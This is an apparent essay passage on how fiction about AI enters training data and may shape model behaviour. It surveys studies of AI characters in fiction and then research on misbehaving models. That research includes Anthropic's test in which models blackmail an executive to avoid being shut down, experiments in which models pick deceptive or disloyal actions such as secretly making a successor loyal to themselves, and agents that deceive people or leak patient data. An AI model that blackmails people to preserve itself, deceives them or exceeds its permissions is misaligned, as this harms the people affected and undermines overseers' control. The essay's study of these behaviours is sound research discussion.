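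AO3 stories had already reached training data. The Organization for Transformative Works found them in Common Crawl, a free collection of web pages that developers use to train models such as those behind ChatGPT. In December 2022 it asked Common Crawl to stop copying the archive, but it couldn't remove what was already there. A fan writer at Gizmodo was dismayed to learn that the copied pages probably included the writer's own stories. Allard School of Law's *AO3 vs AI* gives further evidence from the output of a writing tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3, which drew on a trope found almost only in fan fiction.

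Ranking can still affect training data if developers use it to select texts. A collection of r/WritingPrompts comments on Hugging Face records the score that readers gave each one, from −1,101 to about 23,100. A developer who kept only the high scorers would be training on what the forum's readers prefer, and in the example the hostile share would move back towards 67 per cent. The AO3 copy doesn't include readers' reactions, so a developer would first have to get them from somewhere else.

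Novels are the best-documented fiction in training sets. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) explains that the first GPT model learned from BookCorpus, a collection of about 7,000 novels, and that Google's BERT learned from the same novels plus Wikipedia. The books came from Smashwords, where authors publish their own ebooks, so many count as amateur fiction. Roland and So describe the collection as commercial fiction, with a lot of romance and fantasy and some bestselling authors, but a self-published novel can be both amateur and commercially successful. They also cite an investigation of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA, about a third of which were fiction. The novelists they name from that set, such as Margaret Atwood and Stephen King, had professional editors.

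There doesn't seem to be a reliable estimate of how much of a web crawl is creative writing. For scale, the 61.5 billion words that Frens and colleagues collected from Fanfiction.net would make up about 0.6 per cent of a training set of ten trillion words, and the stories with an AI in them would make up much less.

Some of the newer stories may be written by AI models rather than amateurs. In 2023 the Organization for Transformative Works said that AO3's terms allowed AI-generated stories if they otherwise qualified as fanworks. A crawler that collects stories from the archive now can pick up android characters generated by models that were already trained on text about Connor.

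## What corpus studies of AI characters have counted

The example of repeated critique assumed a hostile AI in 20 per cent of first drafts, but that figure was invented. Researchers have counted AI characters in films and published books, and one study collected stories from ordinary people. The results vary, partly because each study chose its stories differently and partly because few measured hostility directly.

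### 115 machines, and only one HAL

For *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (2022), Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues picked 115 AI systems with help from six critics and a writer from Japan's association of science fiction writers. The systems first appeared between 1912 and 2019, and 93 came from novels. Of the works, 55 were from Japan and 52 from the United States.

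Two experts scored each AI on nine features: friendliness to humans, range of abilities, consciousness, acting as part of a crowd, connection to a network, language, learning, physical presence and human shape. Their scores agreed closely. A clustering program then used these scores and two rougher measures to sort the AIs into four groups.

| Group | Number of AIs | Example | Commonest work | Mean friendliness (0 to 1) |
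|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46 | Astro Boy | Housework | 0.84 |
| Buddy | 26 | HAL 9000 | Military | 0.56 |
| Infrastructure | 25 | Skynet | Running facilities | 0.82 |
| Machine | 18 | The Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" | Varied, from babysitting to weapons | 0.58 |

The mean friendliness, weighted by group size, is about 0.73, so the typical AI in this sample is fairly friendly to people. But individual AIs can differ greatly from their group's average. Skynet, which tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, is in one of the two friendlier groups because the program sorted AIs by all their features, and Skynet resembles other large networked systems. The differences in friendliness between the groups were not statistically significant.

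The bigger problem is that the experts chose for variety. They took the original when several AIs were alike, and the most unusual one when a story had several. If five hundred writers had copied HAL, the sample would still include only the original. This is a sensible way to map the kinds of AI that people have imagined, but it can't show how common each kind is.

### A list from memory

Film and television look gloomier. Christopher Noessel, who blogs about the interfaces in science fiction, began his list at a retreat in Norway, where a workshop of eight people listed every on-screen AI they could think of. Sci-fi interfaces' *What AI Stories Aren’t We Telling (That We Should Be)?* explains that he then added titles from Wikipedia and IMDb, bringing the total to more than a hundred films and series.

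For Sci-fi interfaces' *Untold AI* (2018), Noessel rated each film and television show from −2 to 2 by how negative or positive it was about AI. *The Terminator* got −2, and *Star Trek: The Next Generation* got 2 for the android Data. The average was slightly below zero, and the most negative works were early ones, from around the time of *Metropolis*. A rating for a whole story can hide differences between its characters. The *Transformers* films scored 0 because their good machines balance their bad ones, but a film about a single ambiguous machine would get the same score.

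Noessel later rated characters one at a time, on a five-step scale from very good to very evil. *Gendered AI* (Sci-fi interfaces, 2019), which covered 327 AI characters, reports a roughly even split between good, neutral and evil, with slightly more evil than good. Noessel calls the ratings wholly subjective. One of his rules also affects the result, because a character who has to obey somebody else can be rated no worse than "somewhat evil". That rule would keep Mother, the obedient and deadly computer in *Alien*, from being rated "very evil".

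Noessel's list also gives extra weight to works that people remember or that have sequels, and it includes five *Terminator* films. He acknowledges this bias, and thinks popular works should count for more because he wants to know what the public learns about AI from the screen. He may be right for that purpose, but such a list would never include an amateur's story with twelve readers, even though a web crawler would copy it.

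Noessel's explanations for his findings resemble the craft hypothesis. He calls AI an "easy" villain because a film can make it purely evil without condemning any country or ideology. He also suspects, much as Yudkowsky once did, that a benevolent superintelligence may make a dull story. These are an experienced viewer's guesses, and he did not test them.

### Counting words instead of characters

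Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, used software instead of hand ratings. They searched IMDb for films about robots and artificial intelligence, found 113, and ran 565 pages of synopses through a program called Alceste, which cuts text into short passages and groups those that share vocabulary. The program placed 73 per cent of the passages in six groups, which the researchers then named. The largest was "antagonist", with 27 per cent of the classified text, followed by "support" with 22 per cent. The others were "relationship", "production", "rule" and "institution".

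The 27 per cent figure is a share of text, not the share of films in which AI is the villain, and it would fall to about 20 per cent if it included the passages that the program couldn't place. The typical words of the "antagonist" group, such as "grab", "door", "shoot" and "truck", would also appear in a chase scene where a robot carried a child away from gunmen. *RoboCop* is in this group, although its title character is the hero. The group consists mainly of the *Terminator* films, and the "support" group is mostly *Star Wars*, so two franchises account for much of the contrast between hostile and helpful machines.

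Beentjes's master's thesis, *Navigating AI Portrayal in Speculative Fiction (1950-2015)* (2023), tried to count words only in sentences about AI. Most of its 39 books came from a list of 300 fiction and non-fiction works that Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal had compiled to study people's hopes and fears about intelligent machines. According to Beentjes, Cave and Dihal found that people recognise both sides, hoping, for instance, that AI will let them live longer and fearing that they will lose their identity. A novel can express such fears about what AI might do to human life without including a machine that lies.

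Beentjes kept the fiction from the right period that was available on the Internet Archive and added five other books. To find sentences about AI, a program hid words in each sentence, used a language model to predict what could fill the gap, and accepted the sentence if any predicted word might refer to a living thing. It then searched for words related to "helpful" and "doom", positive and negative words, and words of joy and fear.

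The filter accepted far too many sentences, including "Now, there were screams nearby" and a line from *The Stepford Wives* about a nice town with nice people. In the novel *Cinder*, it classified a girl's remark about a prince's age as a sentence about AI but missed a nearby sentence that mentions an android by name. Beentjes reports these mistakes and says the method needs revising, but argues that the results should still point in the right direction because all the books are about AI. That may be true for a book's mood, but the results are a poor guide to how its machines behave, because a human's scream would count as fear in a sentence about AI.

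### How hostile the famous ones are

About a third of Noessel's characters are evil, and the AIs chosen by Osawa's experts lean towards friendliness, so neither sample supports the common belief that fictional AIs are mostly villains. The samples may differ because Noessel's is mostly American film and television and Osawa's is mostly novels, nearly half of them Japanese, or because people list different machines when they work from memory than when they look for unusual ones.

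The middle of the scale is harder to interpret because Noessel's neutral category includes characters who keep to their principles but are hostile to outsiders, characters whose good and bad actions roughly balance, and Marvin, the gloomy robot in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. A developer worried about deception would want to know which neutral characters lie, but none of these studies reports separate counts of AIs that deceive people or take revenge on them.

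Famous works can make the AI characters of amateur fiction seem either more or less threatening than they are. The game *Detroit: Become Human*, in which androids rebel, would be a single entry in a list of famous titles, but it could contribute thousands of stories to a random sample from AO3, many of them about an android who wants affection. A random sample from r/nosleep would presumably lean toward threatening machines, most of them too obscure for any expert to have heard of.

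### Stories by people who aren't writers

Beguš's *Experimental narratives* (2023) is the study that comes closest to amateur fiction. In June 2019 she recruited 250 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and asked them to continue a story in 150 to 500 words. Half received a prompt in which a human creates an artificial human and falls in love with it, and half received one in which a different human falls in love with it.

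All the participants were from the United States, spoke English as their first language, and were between 19 and 79 years old. Beguš pointed out to Pohl of UC Berkeley that most people are not professional writers and said, "I was interested in that averageness." One man said he was not much of a writer but had tried to be imaginative.

Beguš's participants differ from the amateurs on story websites, who write because they want to and often for readers they know. Eight participants wrote down their thoughts about the prompt instead of a story, and eleven copied some of their text from the internet. But the experiment is useful for testing the craft hypothesis because no critique group reviewed the drafts, so they show what people do with an artificial human before anyone asks them to raise the stakes.

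In March 2023 Beguš gave the same prompts to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and collected 20 stories per prompt from each model, 80 in all. A year later she added 50 stories from Meta's Llama 3, which she found almost indistinguishable from GPT-4's. All these models are now several generations old.

The people and the models both wrote about love and how unusual it was. Beguš found other themes only in the human stories, including loneliness (25 stories), grief (11), an obsession with creating life, and violence towards humans and humanoids. In one of these stories, a man, Robert, spends seven years in his garden telling an android, Sarah, about his life. After he dies in his sleep, Sarah waits for him to get up. When she realises that he won't, she rings the fire department, erases her memories of him and shuts down. His son's family renames her Judith and makes her their nanny.

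The models' stories were much more alike. Typically, a brilliant scientist in a bustling city creates a humanoid, somebody falls in love, society has doubts, and the last paragraph has a line like "love knows no boundaries". The relationships seldom failed. Beguš found few surprises in the 80 stories, but one was a blackmail plot. A Mr Grayson threatens to expose Dr Elara Morgan's relationship with her creation, Aria, because his organisation wants the technology for an army of humanoids. Aria and Dr Morgan collect evidence against him and save countless lives. By making the blackmailer human, GPT-4 could raise the stakes this high and still keep the AI loyal.

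These results don't establish that people write dangerous machines and models write kind ones, because the study's theme of violence includes violence against the artificial humans, and Beguš doesn't report how often each side was the attacker. Her list of ten common endings includes the creation killing its creator, the creator destroying the creation, the couple living happily ever after, and the artificial human becoming independent and leaving, but she doesn't report how often any of them occurred. She does give exact figures for gender. The artificial human was female in 68.8 per cent of the human-written stories and male in 26.8 per cent. The data are public, so other researchers could also count the killings.

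The prompts also affect the answer. They ask for a love story, which probably makes the artificial human more sympathetic than it would be in a story about a spaceship or a hospital rota. The models' cheerfulness may have come from post-training, in which developers trained them to avoid distressing people. If so, it is weak evidence about the AI characters in the fiction they learned from.

Beguš asked her participants what had influenced them. They most often mentioned the film *Her* (10 people), followed by *Ex Machina* (8) and *Frankenstein* (6). The creation kills people in *Ex Machina* and *Frankenstein*, and leaves in *Her*. Participants mentioned film and television more than any other source, which fits the suspicion that amateurs borrow their AIs from the screen, though the numbers are small.

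### Who else is lying?

In another story Beguš quotes, an android called Eve is on a date when the man who made her walks up to the table. She introduces him as her brother. A researcher counting deceptive AIs would have to include her, though her lie does little harm.

The humans in these stories behave worse. An inventor called Louis sells an android for 50 million dollars to a man who marries her. Louis then pays somebody to sabotage the man's car and programs the android to forget her husband. Another inventor, Eric, tells his creation that her memories are wrong because she has had an accident. Christina's android leaves her for another woman, so she secretly implants a chip to keep watch on him. Across the four stories, three humans and one android deceive somebody. Beguš chose the examples for other reasons, so they don't show how common deception is in such stories, but mentioning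 only Eve would mislead readers.

A larger count can mislead in the same way. Suppose a researcher reads 100 amateur stories, each with one AI, and finds that 30 of the AIs deceive somebody. The stories also have 400 human characters, of whom 40 deceive somebody. The AIs look three times as dishonest as the humans, at 30 per cent against 10 per cent.

But 300 of the humans are bus drivers and neighbours who appear for a line or two, and only 10 of those lie. The other 100 have parts as big as the AIs', and 30 of them lie. The AIs are therefore no more dishonest than the humans who matter as much to the plot. If only 10 of those 100 humans had lied, the AIs would stand out, even though the number of dishonest AIs would still be 30.

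Testing the craft hypothesis requires comparing AI characters with human ones, because workshop advice might make every character more likely to lie. Fiction would then contain many dishonest AIs even though writers weren't singling machines out. The comparison may matter less for training. If 30 per cent of AI characters are dishonest, a language model might learn to predict that AIs will be dishonest, however often the human characters lie. Developers count the documents that mention AI when they filter training data by keyword, but these counts don't show how often AI characters lie or whether they lie more than human characters do.

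### 304 questions for every story

In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) show that language models can do much of the reading needed to compare characters in thousands of stories, which would take human readers years. They took 10,272 short stories by human authors from published anthologies and had a model write a prompt that could have led to each one. Five other models then wrote a story for every prompt, apart from a few refusals. Together with the human stories, this made a collection of about 61,600 stories, with an average length of 4,753 words.

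To build a list of questions to ask about each story, the researchers had a model turn 600 of the stories into structured notes on characters, events, setting and so on. The model then compared the notes on stories with the same prompt and proposed questions whose answers would distinguish the authors. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had 304 questions. One question is whether the protagonist's choices or outside events bring about the resolution. Another is how far a revelation makes the reader reinterpret earlier scenes. A model then answered all 304 for every story, giving nearly 19 million answers. Including the machine-written stories, the whole job cost about $4,400, or seven cents a story.

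A program could separate human from machine stories with a score of 93.2 out of 100 using only the answers to the questions that weren't about style. Some of the differences concern craft conventions. The protagonist's choices resolved the plot in 69 per cent of the machine stories but only 46 per cent of the human ones, so the machine stories better fit the convention that protagonists should have agency. The human authors, who were all published, made readers reinterpret more after a surprise and more often wrote morally ambivalent protagonists (59 per cent against 38). Events escalated least in the stories by Anthropic's Claude. These differences suggest that stories that follow one convention don't always follow the others.

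For a study of AI characters, StoryScope's method is more useful than its results, because its stories passed through editors and its main findings don't concern AI characters. Its questions also came from a search for differences between humans and models, so the search might have missed a habit they share, such as giving every fictional computer a secret. A new study would need its own questions, with the answers checked by hand. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) makes such a check by comparing StoryScope's answers with the author's own coding. *CraftAlign* (2026) uses StoryScope's questions to guide the revision of machine-written stories.

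### How to test the craft hypothesis

A good test would need a survey of existing stories and an experiment with new ones. For the survey, researchers would pick stories with an AI in them at random, regardless of votes, from several sites with different conventions, such as r/nosleep and AO3. Stories from before 2023 would be safest, because amateurs may have started using language models around then. Beguš cites research from that year which found that a third to a half of Mechanical Turk workers were using them for their tasks.

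Readers would then code deception and retaliation separately. A character deceives when it tries to make another character believe something it knows is false, and retaliates when it harms somebody for something they did to it earlier. Readers would code the rota AI that forged Mr Osei's letter only for deception, and the one that sent both nurses on their break while he had chest pains only for retaliation. The one that kept the party secret would get neither code, because it told Bridget that it was keeping a promise. Harm done on somebody's orders needs its own code, because the results would otherwise leave out Mother.

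For every AI, the readers would answer the same questions about a human character with a similar-sized part in the same story. They might be quicker to see a lie in a machine than in a human, so it would help to hide which character is the AI. With StoryScope's structured notes, a program could replace labels such as "the AI" and "the nurse" with neutral names before anyone codes the character, though some stories would still reveal which is the AI.

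Two people should code the same stories independently, and the researchers should report more than how often they agreed. If two coders each find retaliation in 10 of 100 AIs, but only four of their picks match, they agree on those four and on the 84 that neither picked, or 88 per cent of the AIs. But coders who each picked 10 at random would agree on 82 per cent on average, because most AIs don't retaliate. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (88 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82), or 0.33. Osawa and colleagues reached 0.86, and Russell and colleagues averaged 0.84 between humans and the model. An average over many questions can hide a bad result on one of them, so deception and retaliation would each need their own figure.

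The survey could show where dishonest AIs are common, but not whether advice made them so. To test that, researchers could ask people to write a story about an assistant who is about to be replaced. Half of the writers, chosen at random, would write about an AI and the other half about a human clerk. After the first draft, each writer would get one randomly assigned comment: raise the stakes, make the assistant want something, surprise the reader, or describe the place more vividly. Everyone would then revise, and the coders would not know which draft they were reading or which comment the writer had received.

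The comment about description is a control, since people change things whenever they revise. If the craft hypothesis is right, more assistants should start lying or taking revenge after the other three comments than after that one, and the increase should be larger for AIs than for clerks. An equal increase among clerks would mean that the advice makes assistants in general behave worse. The advice would not explain the change if AIs started lying or taking revenge just as often after the comment about description.

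Suppose that 15 per cent of the friendly AIs turn hostile after the comment about stakes and 5 per cent after the one about description. An 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference would require about 140 friendly first drafts in each group, by a standard calculation. If a fifth of first drafts already have a hostile assistant, each group needs 175 writers. Four comments and two kinds of assistant make eight groups, or 1,400 writers. This is feasible, since Beguš collected 250 stories in a day, but showing that AIs change more than clerks could require many more writers.

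Paid strangers responding to one scripted comment do not reproduce a real workshop. Members of real writing groups could supply their first drafts, marked copies and revisions. But nobody assigned those comments at random, and a critic may well have asked for higher stakes because the story was already heading towards a disaster.

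## Whether stories about AI change how models behave

In the best-known test of AI misbehaviour, run in 2025, Anthropic put language models in charge of email at an invented company called Summit Bridge. The AI could learn from the messages that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 usually wrote to Kyle and threatened to tell his wife. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) puts its blackmail rate at 96 per cent, the same as for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta blackmailed Kyle in 80 per cent of runs, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 79 per cent.

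These figures don't measure how often AI blackmails people in ordinary use, where Anthropic says it hasn't seen the behaviour. The researchers gave each model a goal, a threat to that goal and a way to remove the threat. They also wanted a memorable result. A member of Anthropic's alignment team said the exercise gave them something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" (reposted by the blogger Willison, 2026).

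The scenario is well constructed as a story. The AI has a goal and something to lose, and someone has planted the secret it will need. If language models learn from stories how an AI behaves, a prompt like this should bring out that behavior.

### Three explanations

Kutasov and colleagues started with three possible reasons why Claude blackmailed Kyle:

1. Anthropic's training in good behaviour had accidentally encouraged it.
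2. The model had drawn a wrong lesson from some other part of its training, such as the part that makes it more capable.
3. The safety training had a gap, and there the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

Kutasov and colleagues now think the third possible cause is largely responsible. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the Assistant answered a user's request without using any tools. But at Summit Bridge, the model had an email account and had to act by itself. They suggest that it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it with what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in that position.

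To test for a gap, researchers added descriptions of tools to the training conversations and varied the background instructions more. Although the tools were no help with the tasks and the users' requests stayed the same, misbehaviour on the researchers' tests fell faster than with the original conversations.

The researchers also trained a smaller model further with rewards and tracked its misbehaviour, which fell even in a version that had received no special preparation. The rewards therefore didn't seem to be causing the misbehaviour. But they used only tasks aimed at making the model harmless, because those were the most likely to help. The result counts against the first explanation more than the second, since rewards for other work, such as coding, could still have caused misbehaviour.

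*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes another Anthropic experiment, in which rewards did lead to misbehaviour. A model that learned to cheat on its tasks began to misbehave more widely. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat but not when it worked as an agent, which fits the idea of a gap. The wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers used documents resembling pretraining text to break the link between cheating and being bad.

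### An AI by another name

Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether Claude Sonnet 4 behaves differently when it isn't playing Claude. They gave the model a scenario in which an AI can sabotage cancer research, and varied the AI's name. The model misbehaved significantly more often under randomly chosen names than as Claude, though it still misbehaved quite often as Claude.

This suggests that safety training tied some of the good behaviour to one character, and that the model lost part of it when the prompt cast it as another. It doesn't show where the model learned to play the other character. The name might also work as a simple cue if it came up often enough in the safety training. The reported result is for the sabotage scenario, not Kyle's emails, so the effect on blackmail could be larger or smaller.

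### From an inference to a headline

Kutasov and colleagues could test the tools, the name and the effect of new training documents. Their view that science fiction was the source remains an inference. To check it, they would have had to pretrain a model without science fiction and then show it Kyle's emails. In a statement quoted by The Next Web, Anthropic blames "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", which would also cover news reports, research papers and forum arguments.

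The Next Web covered Anthropic's explanation under a headline about Claude learning to blackmail from stories. The article lists Reddit threads about Skynet and fan fiction about HAL among the likely sources, so the link to amateur fiction comes from a journalist, not an experiment. The article calls Anthropic's explanation plausible but says it is harder to tell whether it is complete.

Tests of AI often become more dramatic in the retelling. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) opens with the historian Yuval Noah Harari telling a television audience that GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a puzzle for it by pretending to have poor eyesight. The essay calls this account "wildly misleading". Such retellings end up on the web, where developers may collect them to train the next model. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem because Anthropic had finished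 pretraining both of their main models before it published the blackmail study. The training data of newer models probably includes many accounts of that study.

### Pretraining with and without AI

Tice and colleagues directly tested what text about AI does in pretraining by pretraining several models on different amounts of it. The models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and each cost about $35,000 to train. Each trained on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, then on 50 billion more tokens in midtraining.

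For one model, the researchers used a blocklist to remove text about AI from the training data. The blocklist caught general discussion of AI, as well as negative descriptions of intelligent non-human characters such as HAL. It flagged 9.30 per cent of the pretraining data and 7.88 per cent of the midtraining data. The researchers replaced the removed text with repeats of other documents to keep the amount of training data the same. Because the blocklist removed kind AIs along with hostile ones, the experiment tested the effect of nearly all text about AI, not just text about villains.

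Two other models trained on unfiltered text plus extra documents, a technique known as upsampling. Language models wrote nearly 15 million of these documents. Half show an AI doing the right thing in a difficult situation, and half show an AI doing the wrong thing in a similar one. Each model got one kind, which made up about 1 per cent of its training data. A fourth model had neither a blocklist nor extra documents.

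The researchers then asked each model what it would do as an AI in thousands of situations, each with two possible actions. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can either make the new system follow its developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. For 2,671 questions, based on articles and similar writing about AI safety, the extra documents covered the same situations, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. Another 1,503 questions, based on textbook chapters, had no matching documents.

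The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The last two columns show the results after post-training, when the researchers told each model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Model | Articles | Textbooks | Articles, after post-training | Textbooks, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 34 | 31 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 28 | 23 |
| Misalignment documents added | 51 | 40 | 21 | 15 |
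| Alignment documents added | 9 | 6 | 9 | 7 |

Before post-training, the good examples made by far the largest difference. They worked almost as well on the textbook questions as on the article questions, so the model hadn't simply memorised the answers. The bad examples added six points on the article questions and nothing on the textbook questions. Removing talk about AI helped with both sets, but much less than adding good examples.

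Random choice would give a score of 50 per cent, so the 51 per cent could reflect either a slight leaning towards bad behaviour or random answers. Models given the misalignment documents only late in training provide stronger evidence, because they chose the misaligned action too often for chance to explain. Those given the documents in midtraining chose it on 67 per cent of the article questions and 60 per cent of the textbook questions. For those given them in a short extra stage afterwards, the figures were 74 and 68 per cent.

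Small models sometimes pick an answer because it comes first, which may also have distorted the results. Tice and colleagues asked every question in both orders, so a model that always chose the first answer would score 50. The unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to do this, which may have raised its score. But to explain the whole gap between 31 and 45, the tendency would have to determine about three-quarters of the answers (0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 31 ≈ 45). With most prompts, the models picked the first answer between 40 and 60 per cent of the time, which suggests a much smaller effect.

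### A fall from 51 to 21

All four models went through the same post-training, with about two million example conversations and then pairs of replies in which one was better. The model with the misalignment documents fell from 51 per cent to 21 on the article questions, below the unfiltered model's 34, although reading about misbehaving AIs should have left it worse off. It was also lower than the unfiltered model on the textbook questions, where the two had started level.

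Tice and colleagues suggest that a model exposed to plenty of bad behaviour early in training may represent it more clearly, which would make that behaviour easier for post-training to target, but their experiment didn't test this. They also can't explain why the same model's misbehaviour dropped sharply at the start of midtraining, even though its training data still included as many misalignment documents as before.

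The models that got the documents late showed no such fall. After post-training, they still chose the misaligned action on 42 and 43 per cent of the article questions, more than the unfiltered model did. So bad examples did lasting harm when they came at the end of training, but seemed to help when they were spread throughout it.

Stories are spread throughout the web. The results after post-training are mixed about their effect, because removing text about AI reduced misbehaviour, but so did adding text about AIs that misbehave. Chance could explain part of this. The researchers had the resources for only one run of each kind, so they could not measure how much two models trained the same way would differ. Their unfiltered model also reused the pretraining from an earlier project.

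The questions are also very different from Summit Bridge. The models picked a letter rather than sending emails, and at this size they couldn't have handled a realistic agent's task. The figures show what these models predict an AI will do. A larger model with tools might make the same prediction but act differently itself.

### How much of this is fiction

Only some of the extra documents were fiction, and the blocklist didn't separate fiction from other writing either. A model might have learned everything from the invented news articles.

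Tice and colleagues tested fiction separately, but only stories with kind characters. They wrote a good AI into out-of-copyright books, giving Huckleberry Finn, for example, a cheerful and loyal AI companion. They also tried nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous being with a made-up name. Models that read these stories in midtraining did clearly worse on the questions than models that read the targeted documents.

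They offer several reasons. Much of a story is about scenery, plot and other characters, whereas the targeted documents are all about what the AI does. The stories mostly had low stakes, and a small model may not generalize from a story about a raft on the Mississippi to a question about designing its successor. The targeted documents also resembled the questions much more closely.

If the first reason is right, it should also apply to stories about AI villains. An amateur story in which a ship's computer kills the crew may contain two sentences about the computer's decision and fifty about the crew. Such a story could teach a model less about AI than a short article on the same subject. But the researchers didn't train a model on hostile fiction alone, and a model might learn more easily from a murder than from loyal companionship.

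The experiment also included a personality test. In one question, a human asks the AI whether it is all right to destroy somebody's business as revenge, and two of the four possible answers are nasty. Before post-training, the model trained on the good examples scored lower than the unfiltered model on psychopathy and manipulativeness. Post-training removed most of the differences. The test is the closest the experiment comes to measuring retaliation, and the results give little reason to think that text about AI has a lasting effect on that behavior.

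### The employee who expects the sack

Some critics of Anthropic's explanation think the model may have copied a desperate human when it wrote the email to Kyle. An office worker who expects to be fired and knows about the affair has the same motive and means, and novels and newspapers contain many more desperate people than desperate computers.

Anthropic's own research makes this objection easier to believe. It found 171 internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent emotion concepts, including desperation, and that influence what the model writes. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) disputes how much these patterns resemble emotions, because they don't reorganise attention and motivation as a human emotion does. But the objection requires only that a model reading about its own shutdown draws on what it has learned about people in trouble, whether or not it feels anything.

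Tice and colleagues' blocklist removed text about AI but kept text about desperate humans. If humans had been the only source of the misaligned choices, the filtered model should have made as many of them as the unfiltered one, but it made fewer. Human characters might still account for some of the remaining misaligned choices, along with guesswork.

The name experiment fits both views, because a model that stops playing Claude might start playing either a computer from a film or a character who runs on a server but acts like a frightened clerk.

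### Everything in the inbox points one way

Other critics object that the plot leads too plainly to blackmail. An affair revealed in an executive's email is a Chekhov's gun, a detail that readers expect to matter later, and blackmail is its only obvious use. The other emails rule out the alternatives. In an example that Kutasov and colleagues print, a model goes through these alternatives and notes that a colleague has already tried and failed to get the company to reconsider its decision, that the people at the top have approved the shutdown, and that the AI can reach nothing except email. A model trained on many stories can tell that, by convention, blackmail should come next.

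The critics' explanation is more a part of Anthropic's than a rival to it. The scenario gives the AI an opportunity to do harm, and pretraining may lead the model to expect that the AI will take it. The critics argue that the scenario's designers steered the model so strongly toward harm that villains in its training data needed to have very little influence.

Defenders of the test reply that a model which blackmails people whenever its situation resembles fiction would still be dangerous. The elements of the plot also occur in real life, where people email about affairs and companies replace software. The same plot can also end without blackmail. The model in the printed example, which had trained on giving ethical advice, read the emails, considered blackmail as the first of five options and decided to let the company shut it down.

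Small changes to a model's situation can greatly change its behaviour. Hryszko (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?*, reports that when another researcher, Gomez, gave ten models an outside channel for raising concerns, their blackmail rate fell from 38.7 to 1.2 per cent.

Hryszko's experiment changed only how the prompt described the relationship between the AI and the people it worked with, and kept the goals, instructions and constraints the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of coercion fell from 41.5 per cent to 19 per cent. The other three models he tried coerced people too rarely to show a fall, although the change altered their written reasoning. Gemini's rate fell by 22 percentage points when it could reason in a scratchpad first, and by about 7 when it couldn't.

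He blames post-training, which rewards a model both for pleasing users and for suspecting them. He borrows the idea from Arthur C. Clarke, who explained in the novel *2010* that HAL turned on the crew because of contradictory orders. But the result would also fit Anthropic's account, because a prompt that describes a trusting relationship begins a different story.

### Telling the same task as a different story

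None of this isolates the effect of the story. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, came closer, though they weren't studying misbehaviour. They built three games with the same four stages and the same four kinds of action: reading documents, talking to characters, running tests and moving around. The player investigates a disease on an island, a computer fault in an office, or a diamond theft in a Victorian mansion.

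Three models played 1,890 sessions with ten personalities, such as "methodical" or "sociable". The story a model was in explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as its personality did. Models talked most in the disease story, read most in the office and tested most in the mansion. Wang and colleagues think these habits come from pretraining text, in which doctors consult people and detectives look for forensic evidence. The habits did not reliably help the models. In two of the three, more talking in the disease story went with a lower chance of solving it.

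So a story can change what a model does even when the underlying decision stays the same. But a habit of talking to islanders is harmless, and the result doesn't show that thrillers make models blackmail people.

Other experiments varied whether the model thought its situation was real. Hryszko reports that models in the original study blackmailed more often when they treated the scenario as real in their reasoning. This counts against the view that they were only playing along with a fiction, but it is a correlation, and a model can follow the pattern of a story without thinking that it is in one.

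In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4.1 either that its actions had real consequences or that it was in a simulation. It took risky actions in 85 of 400 scenarios (21.25 per cent) when told the consequences were real and in 75 (18.75 per cent) when told it was in a simulation, a difference that could easily be chance.

Their main experiment is more informative. They tested 21 agents on thousands of everyday scenarios in which nobody asked for anything harmful. The agents used blackmail in 0.3 per cent of the scenarios that allowed for it, deceived people in 37 per cent of the scenarios for deception, and leaked sensitive data in 41.5 per cent of those for leaks. In one case, an AI at an overwhelmed hospital sent patient records to an outside service because that was quicker. The 0.3 per cent can't be compared directly with the earlier 96 per cent, because the models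 and situations were different. Still, blackmail was the rarest of these behaviours as well as the most dramatic, and the most common, leaking data, would make a dull story.

A text's effect on a model also depends on whether the model treats it as an example to follow. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an experiment in which prompts presented the same harmful answers either as examples of how to behave or as documents by somebody else. Misaligned replies were 30 to 32 percentage points more common when the answers were presented as examples. If pretraining works in a similar way, a model could be trained on thousands of stories about murderous computers without taking them as a guide to its own conduct. However, the experiment tested only text in the prompt, whereas pretraining trains a model to continue all the text it is given.

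A better test would keep Kyle's shutdown but change the plotting. In one version of the inbox, the affair would be the only secret. In another, it would be one of twenty, including a manager's gambling debts and someone's plan to move to Portugal, and most would be useless. The assistant would be an AI in half the runs and a human in the other half. If the way the secret is planted matters, blackmail should be rarer in the crowded inbox. If stories about AI matter, blackmail should be more common in both inboxes when the assistant is an AI. A commenter on *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, which defends tests like Anthropic's, asked for a related measure of how strongly a prompt pushes a model to act on its own, so that researchers can compare invented prompts with those that businesses write.

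### Goals without stories

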